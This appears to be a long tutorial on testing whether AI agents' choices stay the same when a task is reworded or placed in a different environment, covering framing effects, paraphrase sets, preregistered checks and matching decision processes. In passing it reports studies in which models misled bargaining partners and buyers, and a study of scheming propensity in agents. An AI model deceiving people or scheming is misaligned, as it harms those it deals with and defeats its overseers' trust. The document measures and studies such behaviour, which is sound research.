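# How to test whether an AI agent's decisions stay the same when the task is reframed

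## What an invariance test compares

An invariance test checks whether a decision-maker chooses the same way when the same decision is worded differently or placed in another setting. Psychologists developed the method on people. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), students chose how to respond to a disease outbreak, and two descriptions of the same options produced opposite majorities. Researchers now run such tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Consistency matters most for agents built from these models, because an agent that repairs or deletes things on someone's behalf will meet the same decision under many descriptions, and its owner will have tested it on only a few.

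Describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains can change a language model's choice. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked six models to choose between saving one third of 600 units for certain and gambling on saving them all. The units were people, thousands of dollars, equipment or hectares of forest. When the models had only the short scenario, all six chose the certain option less often if the text described losses, by 27 to 79 percentage points. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found a similar sensitivity in conversational models but very little in reasoning models. They think the reasoning models behave this way mainly because they were trained in mathematical reasoning.

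### How an agent arrives at a choice

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as to list a folder or start a command, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task ends. Because each draw depends on the text so far, one chance token early on can lead an agent to open a different file and so base its decision on different information.

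Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model samples its next word. If token *i* has the score *z_i* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose a model has to answer A or B and scores A half a point higher. At temperature 1 it answers A about 62% of the time. At temperature 0.1 the division stretches the half point to five points, and it answers A about 99% of the time. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

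A seed is the starting number for the software's random-number generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers, so in principle an experimenter can repeat a run exactly. However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports some variation between runs of cloud-hosted models even at temperature 0.

A *run* is one execution of the agent, from its first instruction to its last action. An invariance test compares *choice rates*. The agent's choice rate for an option is the share of runs in which it takes that option.

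### One decision, two descriptions

Tversky and Kahneman defined a decision problem by its options, their possible outcomes, and the probabilities that connect the two. Agents can look for information before choosing, so tests on them must also specify what information they have or can get. This information can change choices substantially. When Chandramouli and Gernand let models read short cards about the options before choosing, GPT-4.1's rate of choosing the certain option under loss wording rose from 38% to 89% with two cards. The options and stated odds had not changed, but the format of the prompt had, so the cards may not account for the whole increase. A *scenario* is one underlying decision problem with its options, outcomes, probabilities and information.

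In an invented example, a disk holding 600 files has failed, and a file-recovery agent must choose one of two procedures to run. It knows the odds for each.

| Option | Gain frame | Loss frame | Files left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain procedure | Saves 200 files for certain | Loses 400 files for certain | 200 |
| Gamble | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving none | 1/3 chance of losing none, 2/3 chance of losing all 600 | 600 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0 |

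A *frame* is a systematic way of describing a scenario, such as in terms of files saved or files lost. A *wording* is one particular text that expresses a frame. For example, "Procedure A saves 200 files for certain" and "With procedure A you are sure to keep 200 files" are two wordings of the gain frame. Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the chooser's own conception of the problem, which the text only partly controls. In an agent test, it is more useful to call the description the frame, because the experimenter can set it directly.

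The principle under test has a long history in the theory of rational choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, called it invariance and ranked it, along with dominance (never take an option that is worse in some respect and better in none), as the hardest to give up. In Tversky and Kahneman (1992) it has the fuller name *description invariance*: equivalent formulations of a choice problem should give rise to the same order of preference. For an agent that samples its output, the natural version concerns probabilities. If *d* and *d′* are two descriptions of one scenario, then for every option *a*

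P(agent chooses a | d) = P(agent chooses a | d′)

An agent that takes the certain procedure in 70% of runs under both frames satisfies the equation, even though its choice varies from run to run.

The test also doesn't measure whether the agent chose correctly. Both procedures leave 200 files on average, since 1/3 × 600 = 200, and an owner could reasonably want either. This tie makes the test sensitive, because the averages don't favor either option and a small change in wording may be enough to change the agent's choice. For the same reason, a wording effect here would be weak evidence about decisions in which one option is plainly better.

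The invariance principle applies only to descriptions of the same facts. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, distinguishes these from emphasis frames, which emphasize different considerations, as when one speaker presents aid to the poor as a humanitarian act and another presents it as government spending. Someone can respond differently to those two presentations without violating the principle.

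### The disease problem

The file-recovery scenario copies the structure of Tversky and Kahneman's question. They told students that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people, and that the exact consequences of two programs were known. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain program. Another group of 155 read the same story, except that 400 people would die under the first program, while under the second there was a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain program.

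Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of risky choice, explains the reversal by how people value outcomes. People judge gains and losses from a reference point, and each further unit counts for less than the one before. Kühberger gives a standard form of the value function in which a gain of *x* has the value *x* to the power 0.88. On that curve, 200 lives saved are worth about 106 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 278/3, or about 93, so the certain program is preferred. If the reference point is instead "nobody dies", the same curve applies to deaths. The certain loss of 400 lives then counts as about 195 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 as about 186, so the gamble looks less bad. This calculation leaves out two parts of the theory: the extra weight on losses, which multiplies both sides equally, and the distortion of probabilities. The frame would make no difference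 if values and probabilities counted in straight proportion.

Later studies also found the effect, but it was smaller. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of this type in which 63% chose the certain gain and 41% the certain loss, a gap of 22 points compared with 50 in the original study. Researchers still dispute whether people read the two descriptions as equivalent, although DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, also found the effect with fuller descriptions.

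### Why two runs can differ

Suppose the file-recovery agent chooses the certain procedure in one run under the gain frame and the gamble in one run under the loss frame. The difference could be a framing effect, but it has three other possible explanations, and an experiment has to account for all of them.

A single pair of runs, one under each frame, gives almost no evidence of a framing effect, because sampling noise alone often makes the two choices differ. If the agent chooses the certain procedure 70% of the time under both frames, the frame has no effect, yet the two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

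The decision the agent faces may also have changed by accident. For example, the loss version may leave out the words "for certain", or the second test folder may contain a note that mentions a backup. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows how hard this is to avoid, even in a few lines of text. Wang and Zhang gave 82 models two versions of a vote in which everyone picks A or B, and anyone who picks B dies if too few others pick B. The share of B answers rose from 4.3% to 68.8%. Wang and Zhang treat the versions as logically equivalent, but the first states that anyone who picks A survives, while a reader of the second has to infer it. The second also gives no outcome for an exact tie. Some of the 64.5-point difference may come from those gaps, but the data can't show how much.

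Recording the choice can also introduce errors. If the certain procedure is option A in one run and option B in the next, a script that counts letters without tracking the order will count a change of choice that never happened. An agent may write that it will choose the certain procedure and then launch the gamble, so the result depends on whether the experimenter reads the message or the command log. The result also depends on how the experimenter counts answers that fit no option. In Wang and Zhang's data, 98 of 1,640 replies to the first version and 166 of 1,640 to the second chose neither letter, and they kept these replies in the total. Excluding them raises the share of B answers under the second version from 68.8% to 76.5% and widens the gap between the versions to 72 points.

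A *framing effect* is the difference in choice rate between frames that remains after accounting for run-to-run noise and the effects of individual wordings, provided the scenario itself stayed the same. Individual wordings matter because a model can react to a particular sentence rather than to the frame it expresses. Chandramouli and Gernand tried two paraphrases of each original scenario, and without cards the gap between the gain and loss frames varied across versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) distinguishes framing effects, which push answers in a particular direction, from general sensitivity to prompts, which makes answers unstable.

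A test that compares only choices can miss a framing effect that shifts a model's preference without changing its choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a model, Jev, that took the certain option in all 500 runs under a gain frame and in 485 of 500 under a loss frame. Jev's choices were nearly invariant, but the probability it assigned to the risky option was on average 34 points higher under the loss frame, so a scenario with slightly better odds for the gamble might have shown a large effect on its choices.

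### One agent many times, many people once

Tversky and Kahneman's 72% and the file-recovery agent's choice rate measure different things. The first is the fraction of people who picked an option, and the second is the fraction of repeated queries in which a model picked an option. Ge and colleagues put these two kinds of fraction on opposite sides of one formula, which is sound despite the difference.

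Each student in the disease study answered one version once, so the 72% describes a population. It is equally consistent with 72 students in 100 always choosing the certain program while the rest never do, and with every student being 72% likely to choose it. If each person's answers are fixed and the two groups are alike, the figures imply that between 50% and 72% of people would take the certain program in the first version and the gamble in the second, but there is no way to tell which people. An agent's runs all come from one system, so a choice rate of 72% estimates that system's probability of choosing the certain procedure under that wording and at that temperature.

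More runs of one agent on the same prompts make the estimate more precise, but they do not show how that agent would respond to new scenarios or how other agents would behave. Chandramouli and Gernand argue that runs are independent of one another when each uses a fresh conversation and a fixed prompt, but their error margins mainly reflect repetition on the same prompts. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists pseudoreplication, or counting dependent observations as independent, among the common failures in this field.

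Repeated runs don't reproduce the spread of a human population very well. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that the variance between runs of GPT-5-mini on the same description of a person was about 12% of the variance among real people that such descriptions don't explain. *CogGym* (2026) found that repeated runs at temperature 1.0 recovered between 10% (Claude Opus) and 72% (GPT-5.2) of human variability.

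Pooling many models raises the population problem again. Wang and Zhang's 4.3% and 68.8% are averages over 82 systems and may not describe any single one. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%. Even the Mistral change doesn't have to reflect a strong preference, because at the temperature used, 0.1, a model with a slight preference for one option chooses it almost every time.

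In one respect, an agent is easier to test than a person. A person who has answered the first version remembers it when answering the second, which is a good reason to use separate groups. However, *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that the reversal survives when the same people answer both versions within minutes. An agent that starts in a new conversation, on a disk restored to its original state, carries nothing over, so the experimenter can test the same system on both frames as often as the budget allows.

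### The order of an experiment

Lin warns against changing the order of an experiment's stages, because a good design needs a measure that already works, and nobody can validate a measure before deciding what claim it should support. For the file-recovery agent, the experimenter first writes down the scenario, including the two procedures, the 600 files, the odds, and everything the agent can find out. The experimenter then writes several wordings of each frame and, if the claim is to extend beyond wording, creates several environments with different tools, file names or cover stories. The experimenter checks that every variant still poses the same decision, defines what will count as a choice, and tests the recording on a few runs. Repeated runs on one unchanged variant then show how often the agent chooses differently on the same task. The experimenter uses that figure to set the number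 of scenarios, wordings and runs, as well as the equivalence margin, which is the largest difference in choice rate that will count as no difference. Chandramouli and Gernand set theirs at 10 points, after a first study of 360 runs and before the 11,160 that followed. The main experiment starts only after these steps, with a fresh conversation and a restored disk for each run and the order of the options shuffled. The analysis compares choice rates between frames, allowing for noise and for differences between wordings. The experimenter claims invariance only if the whole range of plausible differences lies inside the margin.

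## Building sets of paraphrases

After writing down a scenario, the experimenter needs a set of texts that describe it. The texts must all give the agent the same facts but differ from one another in ways the experimenter has chosen. To build the set, the experimenter lists the facts that must not change, chooses the kinds of rewriting, generates candidates, removes near-duplicates, and freezes the set before the first test run.

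For the file-recovery agent, the list of facts starts with the numbers: 600 files, two procedures, and the possible outcomes of each procedure with their probabilities. It should also include facts that a writer could easily drop or alter while rewording. The agent can run only one procedure, and only once. No backup exists. The files are equally valuable, and nobody has told the agent which procedure to prefer.

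The simplest way to protect these facts is to put most of them in a passage that stays the same in every prompt. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, used the same block of rules in every prompt of a bargaining task and changed only a short passage after it. The file-recovery prompts can also use a fixed opening, such as "A disk holding 600 files has failed. You can run one of two procedures, once. There is no backup, and any file you don't save is gone for good." Only the descriptions of the two procedures then vary. The result is narrower, because the test no longer covers rewordings of the opening.

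### Neutral rewriting and directional reframing

A neutral rewrite changes the text but gives no reason to expect the agent's choice to shift toward one option. The experimenter can swap synonyms, restructure sentences, reorder facts, lengthen or shorten the text, or change how formal it is. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) lists eight types of rewrite, but two of them move the problem into an academic or business context, which changes the cover story as well as the wording.

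It helps to record which kind of rewriting produced each paraphrase, because the effects of different kinds can cancel out when averaged. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) rewrote multiple-choice questions in five controlled ways: new prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English. On a test of social stereotypes, the accuracy of one model, Llama-3-8B, fell by only 0.12% on average across the rewritten questions, but rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. A rewrite that the experimenter expects to be neutral may therefore still change a model's answers.

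A directional reframing is one that is predicted to shift the agent's choices in a particular direction. For example, prospect theory predicts that the file-recovery agent will choose the certain procedure more often when the text describes files saved than when it describes files lost.

Negation can also push answers in a predictable direction. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that "they should" take some action or that "they should not". A model counted as endorsing the action if it agreed with the first statement or disagreed with the second. Four small models endorsed the action 24% of the time with "should" and 77% of the time with "should not". This means they disagreed with about three quarters of the statements in both cases, as they would if they had ignored the word "not".

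Rejecting both statements isn't always a mistake, since an action can be permissible without being required. Elkins and Chun found only one explicit judgment of that kind in 198 human-coded responses. Recording which procedure the file-recovery agent launches avoids the problem, because the agent has to launch one of them.

Elkins and Chun also tried a more elaborate pair of statements: "They should [goal] even if it means they must [action]" and "They should not [goal] if it means they must [action]". With this pair, the small models' endorsement reached 100%. But the pair also adds a condition and draws attention to the goal, so Elkins and Chun don't attribute its effects to negation alone. The effect of a frame is easier to interpret when the paired statements differ as little as possible in other ways.

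### Why each frame needs several wordings

If each frame has only one text, nobody can tell whether the agent reacted to the frame or to something else in that text. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), the gain template gives the chance that an action "will lead to" a good outcome, and the loss template gives the chance that it "will not lead to" that outcome. If the action has a 70% chance of success, the gain text uses the number 70 and the loss text uses 30. A model that gives more cautious advice after the loss text might be responding to the loss frame, the word "not" or the smaller number. Filling the same templates with more actions and probabilities can't separate these explanations.

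Running the same wordings more times doesn't show how much the gap between frames depends on the wording either. Chandramouli and Gernand ran each model 120 times per frame on their original wordings, but they still needed paraphrases to find this out.

A little algebra shows why. Let *r* be the rate at which the agent would choose the certain procedure over very many runs on one text. This rate has two parts,

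r = m + e

where *m* is the average rate over all acceptable wordings of the frame and *e* is the amount by which this particular wording departs from that average. With one text per frame, the difference between the two rates is

r_gain − r_loss = (m_gain − m_loss) + (e_gain − e_loss)

The experiment measures only the total on the left. More runs make the estimate of that total more precise, but they don't show how much of it comes from the frame and how much from the wordings.

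Using several wordings per frame reduces the part of the difference between frames that comes from wording. If individual wordings typically shift the choice rate by *s* points and the experimenter averages over *k* unrelated wordings in each frame, that part is typically *s* × √(2/*k*) points. For *s* = 10, that is about 14 points with one wording per frame and about 6 with five. Pairing each gain wording with a loss wording of the same structure can reduce it further, because any effect the two texts share cancels out of the difference.

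Psychologists have long known about this problem. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl point out that researchers usually treat a shortage of test materials as a limit on how far a result generalizes. They argue that it also threatens construct validity, which is whether the experiment measures what it claims to measure.

### Writing the texts by hand, from templates or with a model

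Someone who writes the texts by hand controls every word and can check each text against the list of facts. But one person's sentences tend to resemble each other, and a writer who knows the hypothesis may make the loss texts more dramatic without noticing. Adding a second writer who doesn't know the experiment's purpose is a simple safeguard.

Templates are fixed sentences with slots for numbers and names. They keep the numbers exact and the frames parallel, but every text reflects the writing habits of whoever wrote the template. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) had agents carry out the steps of a procurement project on request. In one setup, a module identified the step each request meant and blocked any step that wasn't due. When the experimenters rotated among three prepared phrasings of each request, the share of projects completed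 without error barely changed, from 97% to 98%. When they had a different model rewrite the requests, it fell from 100% to 78%.

Nearly all the misidentified requests came from one family of rewrites, which turned "place the main equipment order" into "the major equipment acquisition". The module mistook this for a neighboring step, although an agent working without the module understood it. This weakness had not shown up with the prepared phrasings. One odd phrase can also strongly affect an average, which is a good reason to report results for each wording.

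A language model can write far more paraphrases than a person could. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 exam-style questions, instructing it to preserve the meaning and avoid negations. But GPT-4o mini was also one of the 34 models tested. A model may handle its own phrasing better than other models do, so GPT-4o mini's result may not be comparable with theirs. Chataigner and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving both of their rewriting models out of the test.

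Models also tend to favor certain kinds of paraphrase. When Chataigner and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for paraphrases without specifying a kind, the models mostly made the text more formal or swapped synonyms, and rarely changed prepositions. These proportions are rough because the automatic classifier wrongly accepts many texts. It makes sense, then, to request each kind of rewriting by name and forbid other changes, as they did in their main experiment. Even then, the models often failed. Human reviewers accepted only about 33% of GPT-4o's attempts to switch between active and passive voice, and about 39% of DeepSeek's.

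The file-recovery experiment needs only ten basic texts, so a person can write them all, perhaps starting from drafts by a model that is not being tested. An experiment with hundreds of scenarios will need a model to write most of the texts and people to check them.

### Removing near-duplicates and freezing the set

Near-duplicates make a set look more varied than it is. If two of five wordings are practically identical, averaging over all five reduces wording effects only about as much as averaging over three and a half distinct wordings would. A program can find near-duplicates by flagging pairs of texts that share most of their three- or four-word sequences. A check for exact matches would miss two texts that differ only by a comma. The program should compare texts only within a frame, since each gain text is supposed to resemble its loss partner.

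A set of paraphrases can also include unchanged originals. When none of a model's candidate paraphrases passed their checks, Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence. This left no gaps in the data, but the copies make the model being tested look more consistent than it is. In a small set, it is better to write another candidate.

If more candidates remain than the experiment needs, the experimenter should choose among them by a rule. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers should choose materials mainly to rule out other explanations of a result, rather than to represent the materials left out. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, which he wrote with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, proposes sampling from defined categories by a procedure that others can repeat. For the file-recovery texts, the experimenter could sort the candidates by kind of rewriting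 and draw one of each kind at random. Chataigner and colleagues aimed instead to imitate how real users write. A framing test needs clean comparisons first, but a claim about how the agent will respond to its users also requires texts that resemble what those users write.

The experimenter must then save the final texts in a file before the agent under test sees any of them, along with each text's frame, type of rewriting and writer. At the same stage, the experimenter publishes or stores a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Otherwise, someone who has seen the results could create or remove a framing effect by dropping one wording. Early trials of the software should use other texts.

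### A grid for the file-recovery agent

The set for the file-recovery example has two frames and five wordings of each. All ten texts follow the same fixed opening.

| Wording | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting text | Procedure A saves 200 files for certain. Procedure B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving none. | Procedure A loses 400 files for certain. Procedure B has a 1/3 chance of losing none and a 2/3 chance of losing all 600. |
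| 2. Synonyms | Procedure A is sure to save 200 files. Procedure B has a 1/3 probability of saving every file and a 2/3 probability of saving no files. | Procedure A is sure to lose 400 files. Procedure B has a 1/3 probability of losing no files and a 2/3 probability of losing every file. |
| 3. Syntax | If you run procedure A, 200 files are certain to survive. If you run procedure B, there is a 1/3 chance that all 600 survive and a 2/3 chance that none do. | If you run procedure A, 400 files are certain to disappear. If you run procedure B, there is a 1/3 chance that none disappear and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do. |
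| 4. Fact order | Procedure A saves 200 files for certain. Procedure B has a 2/3 chance of saving none and a 1/3 chance of saving all 600. | Procedure A loses 400 files for certain. Procedure B has a 2/3 chance of losing all 600 and a 1/3 chance of losing none. |
| 5. Length and register | A: 200 saved, certain. B: 600 saved (p = 1/3) or 0 saved (p = 2/3). | A: 400 lost, certain. B: 0 lost (p = 1/3) or 600 lost (p = 2/3). |

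Most of the texts keep the verbs "save" and "lose" because the obvious alternatives add meaning. "Destroy", for example, suggests that the procedure does the damage. The third wording uses "survive" and "disappear" so that the result doesn't depend entirely on one pair of verbs.

Each text also needs a second version in which the gamble comes first and carries the label A, which makes 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 texts. With equal numbers of runs on all 20, an agent that favors the first option or the letter A will do so equally in both frames, so this habit won't look like a framing effect. The design can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter, but a framing test doesn't require that.

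One difference between the frames remains however many wordings the experimenter adds to the grid, because every gain text describes the certain procedure with the number 200 and every loss text with the number 400. A second scenario can remove this difference. If the certain procedure saves 300 of the 600 files and the gamble has a 1/2 chance of saving all of them, both frames contain the same numbers.

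### A preregistered check of the wording

Zaman and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the wording of their frames. They measured how often six models misled others in six tasks, under instructions that ranged from banning manipulation to explicitly permitting it. These frames deliberately change what the agent may do, so the study as a whole isn't an invariance test. But its wording check addresses the same problem of separating the effect of a frame from the effect of its particular wording.

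The main study used one wording for each of five frame levels: prohibitive, pro-social, minimal, selfish and permissive. For the check, Zaman and colleagues wrote two more wordings of each level, one formal and one conversational, and made sure neither mentioned rewards or penalties, which they varied separately. They ran these wordings in a bargaining task, where agents could overstate how much they valued a shared resource, and a sales task, where a seller could mislead a buyer about a product.

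For each wording, they calculated a slope, which is how much manipulation changes from one frame level to the next. They had preregistered three criteria before collecting any data for the check.

| Criterion | Required for every wording | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining: effect of incentives relative to effect of frame | At least 1.15 times as large | 2.83 times (wordings pooled) |
| Sales: effect of task difficulty relative to effect of frame | At least 1.65 times as large | 2.80 times (wordings pooled) |
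| Largest frame slope relative to smallest, within each task | At most 4 times as large | 1.21 times in bargaining, 1.19 times in sales |

These criteria were easy to meet. In their main study, Zaman and colleagues had already found values of 2.31 and 3.35 for the first two ratios, about twice the thresholds. The frame effect could have roughly doubled under a new wording and still met both criteria. Slopes of 0.03 and 0.12 would have counted as similar under the third criterion. The slopes they found were much closer together, at 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 in bargaining and 0.034, 0.031 and 0.029 in sales.

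Choice rates can still differ when slopes are similar. If a new wording had raised the rate of lying by 20 points at all five levels, the slope would have stayed the same. Zaman and colleagues state that the pooled slopes were within 20% of those in the main study, but the published slopes for bargaining are 0.112 and 0.088, a drop of 21%. The minimal level originally added no text, so it is unclear what a new wording of it should contain.

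A stricter criterion for the file-recovery grid would limit how far apart the choice rates for the five wordings of one frame can be. The experimenter could set this limit in percentage points in advance and treat any set that exceeds it as too uneven to summarize with an average.

### An unchanged copy and a reversed text

It helps to include an exact copy of a text already in the set, entered under its own label and run in the same way as the paraphrases. Since the words are identical, any difference between the agent's decisions on the copy and on the original comes from chance or from a fault in the experiment, such as a folder that the software failed to restore. If the decisions on a paraphrase differ from those on the original by no more than this, the experimenter has no evidence that the paraphrase's wording mattered.

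The other control reverses the stakes, so that the agent ought to change its choice. Suppose the certain procedure saves 590 files in one text and loses 590 in the other, while the gamble stays the same. The certain procedure then leaves 590 files in the first case and 10 in the second, compared with an average of 200 for the gamble. A sensible agent will almost always take the certain procedure in the first case and should usually gamble in the second. An agent that reads the number but ignores the verb will choose the same way in both.

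Without this control, an agent that ignores the text can look like one that reads it and is unaffected by the framing. Among the smaller models Lunardi and colleagues tested, less accurate models tended to answer more consistently across paraphrases (a correlation of −0.51). Four of the weakest each got the same score on all six sets of questions, averaging 24% with four options to choose from, as they would if each always gave the same option number. Such a model would look perfectly consistent because the options stayed in their original order. In the file-recovery grid, swapping the options would expose an agent that always picks the first one, but it would take the reversed text to expose an agent that always picks the certain procedure.

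## Building environments that keep the decision fixed

An agent that uses tools learns about its decision from its surroundings as well as its instructions. The file-recovery agent may list a folder, read a disk report and look up a command before it starts either procedure, and all of this can influence its choice. An environment variant changes these surroundings but keeps the scenario. For example, the experimenter could replace the failed disk with a flooding warehouse, so that the agent must save 600 crates of stock instead of 600 files. Plan A saves 200 crates for certain. Plan B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving none.

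Besides these numbers, the two environments have to match in the situations that can arise, the actions available in each situation, the consequences of those actions, what the agent can observe, and how much each outcome is worth. If any of these differ, the agent may have a good reason to choose differently.

### A map between two decision problems

A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical description of a problem in which an agent acts step by step and chance affects the results. *Paying Attention to What Matters* (Wolfe, 2010) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and the expected reward R(s, a) for taking that action. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

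In the file-recovery scenario, the process starts in the state "disk failed". The certain procedure leads to "200 files left" with probability 1. The gamble leads to "600 files left" with probability 1/3 and to "0 files left" with probability 2/3. If the reward is the number of files left, both actions have an expected reward of 200.

Two such processes pose the same decision if a structure-preserving map connects them. Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto proposed this kind of map, called an MDP homomorphism, in 2001, according to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023). The map has a function *f* that assigns each state of the first process to a state of the second. For each state *s* it also has a function *g_s* that does the same for the actions. With a bar marking the second process, the map must satisfy

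R̄(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

P̄(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a), summed over all states s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

The first condition makes matching actions equally rewarding, and the second makes matching results equally likely. The second condition contains a sum because several states can map to one. For example, the disk software may record exactly which 200 files survived, while the warehouse software records only how many crates are left. Every set of 200 surviving files then maps to the single state "200 crates left", whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of those sets.

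If a map like this exists, any optimal way of acting in the second process translates into an optimal way of acting in the first. But this doesn't guarantee the equal choice rates that an invariance test requires. An agent that cares only about the average number of items saved is indifferent between the two options, so it could choose the certain option in the disk version and the gamble in the warehouse version without making a mistake.

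A homomorphism can also match several actions to one, which can distort a test of choices. Suppose the disk has two commands that run the certain procedure and one that runs the gamble, while the warehouse has one command for each plan. An agent that picks commands at random will take the certain option two thirds of the time on the disk and half the time in the warehouse. Matching the actions one to one is safer. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) mentions approximate maps, but an experimenter who builds both environments can usually make the match exact.

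Nobody knows what reward, if any, describes a language-model agent's preferences. Wolfe's framework avoids this problem because its maps can preserve a chosen output of the environment instead of a particular reward. If a map preserves how the agent's actions affect the number of items left, it preserves the decision for every agent that cares only about that number, whether cautious or bold. But the map can't show that the agent values crates in the same way as files.

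### What the agent can observe

An agent often doesn't know which state it is in. Suppose the gamble works only if the disk's index, the record of where each file sits, has survived. There is a 1/3 chance that it has, and the agent can't inspect it. A partially observable Markov decision process describes such cases by adding a set of observations and the probability P(o | s, a) of making observation *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*.

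The agent then has to act on its belief *b*, which gives the probability of each hidden state. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief is

b_new(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

where *N* is the total of the numerator over all states *s′* and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

An extra source of information can therefore change the decision even if it changes nothing else. Say that Plan B works only if the motor of the warehouse pump is dry, which also has a probability of 1/3. To make the warehouse more realistic, the experimenter adds a humidity sensor. It reads "normal" 90% of the time if the motor is dry and 30% of the time if it is wet. After a normal reading, the probability that the motor is dry is

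(0.9 × 1/3) / (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%

Plan B now saves 360 crates on average, compared with 200 for Plan A. After any other reading, Plan B saves only 40. An agent that reads the sensor has a good reason to choose differently from an agent that faces the disk, which gives no such reading.

Wolfe's version of the map for partial information rules this out because it requires matching states to produce matching observations with the same probabilities, and the agent to start with matching beliefs. The experimenter can remove the sensor or give the disk a diagnostic tool with the same error rates.

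When the agent sees the full state, the correspondence between actions can vary from state to state. In a symmetric maze, for example, moving right from one square can correspond to moving up from its mirror image. Wolfe requires a single correspondence for all states when some of them are hidden. If one command ran the certain procedure on some disks and the gamble on others, an agent that couldn't tell the disks apart wouldn't know which option it was choosing.

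### From a failed disk to a flooding warehouse

A table of matching parts is a practical way to write down the map before building the second environment.

| Part of the scenario | Failed disk | Flooding warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 600 files, no backup | 600 crates, no replacement stock |
| Tool that gives the facts and odds | `read_disk_report` | `read_flood_report` |
| Tool for the certain option | `run_procedure_a` | `run_plan_a` |
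| Tool for the gamble | `run_procedure_b` | `run_plan_b` |
| Result of the certain option | 200 files left | 200 crates left |
| Gamble succeeds (probability 1/3) | 600 files left | 600 crates left |
| Gamble fails (probability 2/3) | 0 files left | 0 crates left |
| Available after the choice | Neither procedure | Neither plan |
| Outcome that matters | Number of files left | Number of crates left |

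The row about what is available after the choice is easy to get wrong. In the warehouse, Plan A might be to carry 200 crates upstairs and Plan B to repair the pump. If the software doesn't lock Plan B after the agent chooses Plan A, the agent can carry 200 crates upstairs and then try to save the other 400 by repairing the pump. It then saves all 600 crates with probability 1/3 and 200 otherwise, or about 333 on average.

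This sequence is never worse than the gamble alone and usually better, so a sensible agent will always start with Plan A. The agent can't rescue anything more in the state "200 files left", but it can in the partner state "200 crates left", so the map no longer pairs equivalent states. Someone who compared only the first choices would see more agents take the certain option in the warehouse and might wrongly attribute the difference to the cover story.

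Adding or removing a tool can have a large effect on an agent's behavior. In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, removing a single tool cut the rate of one behavior from 59% to 3%.

### Which changes carry the most risk

The safest changes affect only how the environment presents its data, such as the order of fields or the format of dates. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made such changes to the database of a simulated airline. They changed the field name `flight_number` to `flightNumber`, the time 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM and the status "confirmed" to "CONFIRMED", and wrapped the whole reply in an extra layer. They also renamed the inputs to the agent's tools. Their software translated these names back before carrying out a request, so the request had the same effect as before.

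Even format changes can lose information. The date 2026-04-03 is unambiguous, but 04/03/2026 could mean April 3 or March 4. Rabanser and colleagues' most severe setting, which they didn't use in their main experiment, abbreviates "basic economy" to "Y". Airlines commonly use that letter for ordinary economy, so an agent could mistake it for a different kind of ticket.

Tool names and descriptions are riskier to change because the new wording can favor an option. Changing `run_procedure_a` to `runProcedureA` is harmless, but changing it to `safe_copy` implies that it is the prudent choice. Tool descriptions, logs and error messages that the agent reads can have the same effect. Rabanser and colleagues count renaming as their mildest change, which makes sense because they changed only the style of the names.

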